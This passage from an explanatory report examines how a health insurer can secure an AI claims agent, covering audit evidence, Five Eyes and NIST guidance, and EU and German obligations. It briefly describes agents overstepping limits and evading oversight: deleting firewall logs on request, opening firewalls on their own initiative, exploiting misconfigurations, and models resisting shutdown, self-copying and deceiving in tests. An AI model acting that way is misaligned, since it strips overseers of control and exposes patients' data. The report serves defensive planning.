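A contract is the weakest of the five as evidence that a protection works, but it is the only one that can transfer the loss. The insurer may still recover little, because cloud contracts commonly cap what the provider owes. If the insurer pays 200,000 dollars a year, the cap is one year's fees, and a leak of 100,000 records costs 10 dollars per record to handle, the insurer bears at least 800,000 of the million dollars, and no payment restores the claimants' privacy. A contract is more useful for getting things the insurer couldn't otherwise demand, such as notice of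 an incident within a fixed number of hours, copies of audit reports, and permission to run its own tests.

Certificates and audit reports cover parts of a provider's work that customers can't see, such as staff vetting and access to buildings. AWS has outside auditors test its infrastructure regularly and publishes a list of the services each compliance programme covers. The insurer should look for the specific agent service on that list, since a certificate for the provider's storage service is no evidence about its sandboxes. It should also check the dates, because by December the latest evidence in a report covering January to June is more than five months old, and some agent features may have been added since.

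ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor who grants the certificate has examined the company's processes for managing risk, but has not necessarily tried to break out of a sandbox. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026*, the company has this certificate for several products, including Foundry, the platform its hosted agents run on. Microsoft also argues that organisations need to see what their systems are doing and intervene, "not just assess them before deployment".

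A penetration test comes closer to showing whether a control works. Pluto Security tried to bypass the network restrictions in Anthropic's managed service, and every attempt failed. It also found that the sandbox may be able to contact some Anthropic servers that aren't on the customer's list. The result applies only to customers who turn the restrictions on, and only to the version Pluto tested. Anthropic doesn't keep old versions of a customer's environment settings, so if the insurer changes its list after a test, it needs its own record of which settings each session used.

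Nvidia recommends that vendors state which routes a security claim covers, what it assumes and what it excludes. The insurer can ask for this before it signs a contract. A vendor that claims "the agent cannot send data out" should be able to say whether the claim covers name lookups, email, web searches on the vendor's servers and the model provider.

Attestation gives the most recent evidence about a machine's software but none about the firewall next to it, so a sandbox can be correctly attested and still be connected to the open internet.

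The insurer's own logs are the best evidence of what the agent did, as long as they cover every route. On AWS, the insurer has to turn on network traffic logs, which show addresses and volumes but not content. Another AWS log records who called the agent and which session they entered, so the insurer can find a clerk who used a colleague's session if each clerk has a separate AWS identity. Otherwise, the claims website has to record who was logged in. When the insurer runs the sandbox itself, Anthropic can't see what happens to the session's data there, so only the insurer can log it.

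Logs are also useless if nobody reads them. In the letter, Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, when the review began. An automatic alarm on the first connection to an unlisted address might have exposed the fault in April.

An outside investigator with broad access can combine these kinds of evidence. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts from beyond the period when they occurred. A medium-sized insurer lacks the bargaining power to arrange this. It can read the provider's audit reports once a year, but it should test its own network rules every day with an automated attempt to connect to a forbidden site. The test costs almost nothing and would reveal an open network within a day.

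## What laws, standards and government guidance require

European law requires insurers to test every important system at least once a year. This is binding law, which applies whether or not an organisation agrees to it, and an authority can penalise a breach. Conditions of purchase apply to companies that want to sell to a government, which can buy elsewhere if they don't comply. Voluntary standards and advice carry no penalty of their own. Most official documents about agents are voluntary, and most binding laws cover agents only because they cover software in general.

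### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It gives non-binding advice to governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies recommend dividing networks so that a failure in one agent can't spread, and putting high-risk agents in separate domains. Agents should have to prove through attestation that they are running the expected, unmodified code. Rate limits should interrupt long-running tasks, which also disrupts some attacks. Services should refuse any agent or key that is missing from a register of trusted agents.

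Agents should also have no write access to logs. In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install updates. A dishonest employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies therefore want a person to review every request to delete a log.

The most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Taken literally, this rules out the claims agent, which reads medical records and orders payments. The restriction makes most sense as a starting point, because the agencies also advise starting with low-risk tasks and expanding gradually. The same document recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which agents limited to low-risk work would never take. An insurer that goes beyond the restriction should be able to explain why its controls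 are sufficient.

The guidance barely covers physical protection and gives the same advice for cloud and edge deployments, such as a microVM in a guarded data centre and a computer in a clinic's back office. For industrial equipment, the agencies refer readers to separate CISA guidance.

### NIST's request and the missing overlays

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published in January, asked how threats vary between components on premises, in the cloud and at the edge, and how operators can restrict an agent's environment and undo unwanted actions. NIST named nine questions for respondents with little time to answer first, and the one about hosting was not among them. The request focused on risks that come from the model and set aside flaws that agents share with other software. Many differences between hosting arrangements,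 such as who patches the firmware, concern those shared flaws.

NIST staff summarised the answers a few months later in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

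NIST plans to do some of this adapting through control overlays, which are versions of its control catalogue for one type of system. The catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), also contains the physical controls that FedRAMP uses. An overlay for the claims agent's sandbox might use the catalogue in four ways.

1. **Select a control.** One control in the catalogue blocks network traffic by default and allows it only by exception.
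2. **Fill in its blanks.** The control leaves open which systems it covers, so the overlay specifies every agent sandbox.
3. **Add guidance.** The overlay explains that name lookups count as traffic, and so do web tools on the vendor's servers.
4. **Change what doesn't fit.** Another control protects logs from unauthorised changes. The overlay extends it to the agent's own account, even if that account has administrator rights in the sandbox.

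This example is hypothetical because NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents. In August 2025 it proposed two, one for single agents and one for groups of agents, and planned to release a first public draft for some type of AI early in the fiscal year that began that October. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposals when it was last updated on 20 October 2026. The only overlay text available there was an outline for predictive AI, which covers uses such as credit scoring. NIST says that even finished overlays will be optional.

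The project's title used to refer to "AI Systems". An executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new terms cover the same technology, so "SI agents" in recent US documents are not necessarily more capable than "AI agents" in older ones.

Guidance for companies that train and test agents is more developed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) recommends infrastructure that is discarded after one use, a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for all other necessary traffic. It also says operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and should be able to stop the agents quickly. The ten practices are voluntary and may also apply to companies that deploy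 highly capable agents.

### Extend the old frameworks or write new ones?

Most organisations that responded to NIST want it to extend its existing frameworks. The Technology Policy Institute lists Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the research centre CSET and two trade associations among those that oppose a separate set of rules for agents. The main argument is that a separate framework would make many organisations do much of their work twice. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* notes that many already apply SP 800-53 and have procedures for checking that its controls work. TechNet, a technology trade group quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, also argues that aligning with existing frameworks would help companies deploy agents securely at scale.

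The Five Eyes agencies argue that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. The OCC (2026), which supervises American national banks, tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences, so a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts text.

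Those who want more agent-specific rules argue that the old frameworks rest on assumptions that don't hold for agents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, wants guidance to start from evidence that models have resisted shutdown, copied themselves and deceived people in tests. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, considers identity the neglected problem, arguing that nobody can assess an agent's security without knowing how it gets its credentials and who is responsible for its actions. FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from an American security think tank, stresses the speed of attacks and warns that one malicious instruction in an email is enough to start causing damage before anyone detects it.

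The two sides disagree less about infrastructure than this suggests. A rule that blocks unlisted destinations works the same way whether a person, an ordinary program or an agent tries to connect. Existing frameworks fit agents less well when they depend on who acted and with what authority. One example is the American definition of an incident, to which Anthropic and Microsoft objected. Part of it covers harm "without lawful authority", which may not apply to an agent that uses its own valid credentials.

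NIST, NSA and CISA dealt with this by adding a category, the "control incident", to existing incident-handling procedures. It covers significant actions by an agent that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. If the claims agent opened a firewall on its own initiative to finish a task, that would be a control incident. If it did so because a claimant's letter told it to, the agencies would not treat the event as primarily a control incident, because the agent was following an attacker's instruction. The insurer would need to cut the connection in both cases but would investigate the causes differently.

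Singapore's guidance on AI agents is voluntary, and binding duties come from more general laws. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach. The Cyber Security Agency had already drafted an addendum on agents to its guidelines for AI security. The general laws include the Personal Data Protection Act, under which the privacy regulator can fine a large company up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore.

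Extending the old frameworks works better for sandboxes, networks, storage and buildings, because the existing controls already fit and auditors know how to check them. Incident definitions and agent identity need new text. In a May discussion paper on its planned cybersecurity profile for AI, NIST (2026) considered including a separate section on agents, which would combine the two approaches. But delays weaken the case for extension. More than a year after NIST proposed the overlays, deployers still have to adapt the catalogue to agents without NIST's help.

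### When voluntary standards become conditions

SP 800-53 is voluntary for a private insurer, but American federal agencies have to apply its controls to their own systems. Cloud providers that want to serve those agencies normally need FedRAMP approval, and a provider that falls short can lose that approval and its government customers. The insurer may benefit from these conditions if it uses the same approved service.

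The Technology Policy Institute expects a published NIST standard for agents to spread through insurers and courts as well. Insurers may require businesses to follow it before covering them against cyberattacks, and courts may use it to judge whether a company was negligent. A deployer that ignores voluntary guidance could therefore be uninsured or liable after a leak. The institute also warns that if NIST chose one company's design for agent identity, every competitor would have to build around it. ACT, an association of app developers, fears that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could exclude small companies.

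Some American law already directly binds organizations that deploy agents. HIPAA's security rule requires health insurers to control access to patients' electronic records, log activity in the systems that hold them, and protect the buildings and devices involved. The federal health department can fine violators. The rule makes no exception for agents, so insurers that use them must still provide the physical protection that the Five Eyes guidance leaves out.

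### European Union law

Five European laws affect the infrastructure of an agent like the insurer's. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, and NIS2 covers organisations in important sectors. DORA applies to finance, and the GDPR protects personal data. NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, while the other four apply directly.

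| Law | Whom it binds | Infrastructure measures it names | Who can penalise a breach | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Protection against attacks on data and models; redundancy and backup plans as options | National authorities or the EU's AI Office; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of products | Secure default settings, updates, encryption, a small attack surface | National authorities; up to €15 million or 2.5% | December 2027 |
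| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud and data-centre providers | Backups, access control, encryption; for cloud providers also network segmentation and physical protection | National authorities; maximum of at least €10 million or 2% for essential organisations | October 2024, though many countries were late |
| DORA | Financial companies, including most insurers | Divisible networks, encryption, separate systems for restoring data, regular tests | National financial supervisors; each country sets the penalties | January 2025 |
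| GDPR | Anyone who handles personal data, apart from private individuals | Encryption where appropriate, recovery after failures, regular tests | Data protection authorities; up to €10 million or 2% for poor security | May 2018 |

The percentages are of worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the limit is the higher of the two amounts. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* gives the AI Act figure.

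Article 15 of the EU AI Act leaves many technical choices open. Its text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how they work. It lists attacks such as poisoned training data but doesn't mention sandboxes, firewalls or locked server rooms. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* suggests that containers can help meet the requirement because they isolate the software they run. That interpretation is reasonable, but a container alone would hardly be appropriate for hostile code.

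Technical standards should eventually fill in the details, and a developer that follows an officially recognised one can presume that it complies with the corresponding rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared and that the others were still in development. Their delay was one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

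High-risk systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Replacing an agent's model might count as a significant change, so deployers may not keep the exemption for long. The amended Act mentions agentic AI in a list of codes that describe what testing bodies are qualified to assess, but this adds no security duty.

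The Cyber Resilience Act applies to many of the products companies use to build agent infrastructure. It normally requires an outside assessment of hypervisors, container software and firewalls before they are sold. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have had to report it within 24 hours. The other main duties start on 11 December 2027. The law generally doesn't cover pure cloud services, but NIS2 covers their providers.

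DORA is the most demanding of these laws for a financial company that deploys agents. Its detailed rules require companies to encrypt stored and transmitted data, and data in use where necessary. A company that can't encrypt data in use has to process it in a separate, protected environment or take equivalent measures. DORA also lets European supervisors oversee technology suppliers that are critical to finance. In November 2025 they designated 19 such suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A supplier that doesn't cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

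### What the claims agent's deployer owes in Germany

If the insurer is a private German health insurer and uses the agent to pay claims, the agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists certain uses that control access to essential services as high-risk. For health insurance, the Act's annex specifies assessing people's risk and setting their prices, not adding up invoices. If the insurer also used the agent to set premiums, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027. An insurer that built such an agent for its own use would count as its developer and have to meet Article 15 itself.

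NIS2 doesn't list insurance as a sector, so it affects the insurer mainly through its cloud provider. The Cyber Resilience Act also affects the insurer indirectly, by regulating the companies that make its software and equipment. The insurer's own duties come mostly from DORA, which the financial supervisor BaFin enforces, and from the GDPR, which the data protection authority of its federal state enforces.

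1. **Assess the risks before starting.** The GDPR requires a written assessment when processing is likely to put people at high risk, as large-scale use of medical records by an agent probably does. DORA requires the insurer to identify its important systems and what they depend on.
2. **Control the suppliers.** The insurer has to keep a register of its technology contracts and include the terms that DORA and the GDPR prescribe. If the model runs outside the EU, the insurer also needs a legal basis for sending personal data there.
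3. **Bind suppliers to secrecy.** German criminal law protects the secrets of private health insurance customers. A responsible employee who fails to bind an outside supplier to secrecy can face prosecution if the supplier then discloses a secret.
4. **Protect the data and the machines.** DORA's rules cover encryption, key management, access rights and physical security. The insurer has to apply them to the sandbox and the memory store as well as to its older databases.
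5. **Be able to isolate the agent.** The network must allow the insurer to disconnect or separate affected parts immediately.
6. **Keep usable backups.** When the insurer restores data on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the ones that failed.
7. **Test.** The insurer has to test systems that support important functions at least once a year. BaFin also selects some companies for a simulated attack on live systems, normally every three years.
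8. **Train staff.** The amended AI Act requires deployers to support the AI literacy of employees who work with the system.
9. **Report serious incidents.** The insurer has to inform BaFin of major technology incidents and the data protection authority of personal data breaches that may put people at risk. It must also tell the affected claimants if the risk to them is high.

The reporting deadlines are short. Suppose the insurer learns at 9 am on a Tuesday that its agent has leaked medical records, and classifies the leak as a major incident at 1 pm. It must send BaFin a first notification by 5 pm, four hours after the classification. If it took longer to classify the leak, it would still have to notify BaFin within 24 hours of learning of it. It must also report the leak to the data protection authority by 9 am on Friday, 72 hours after the discovery. If it sent BaFin the first notification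 at 5 pm on Tuesday, it must send a more detailed report by 5 pm on Friday and a final one within a month after that.
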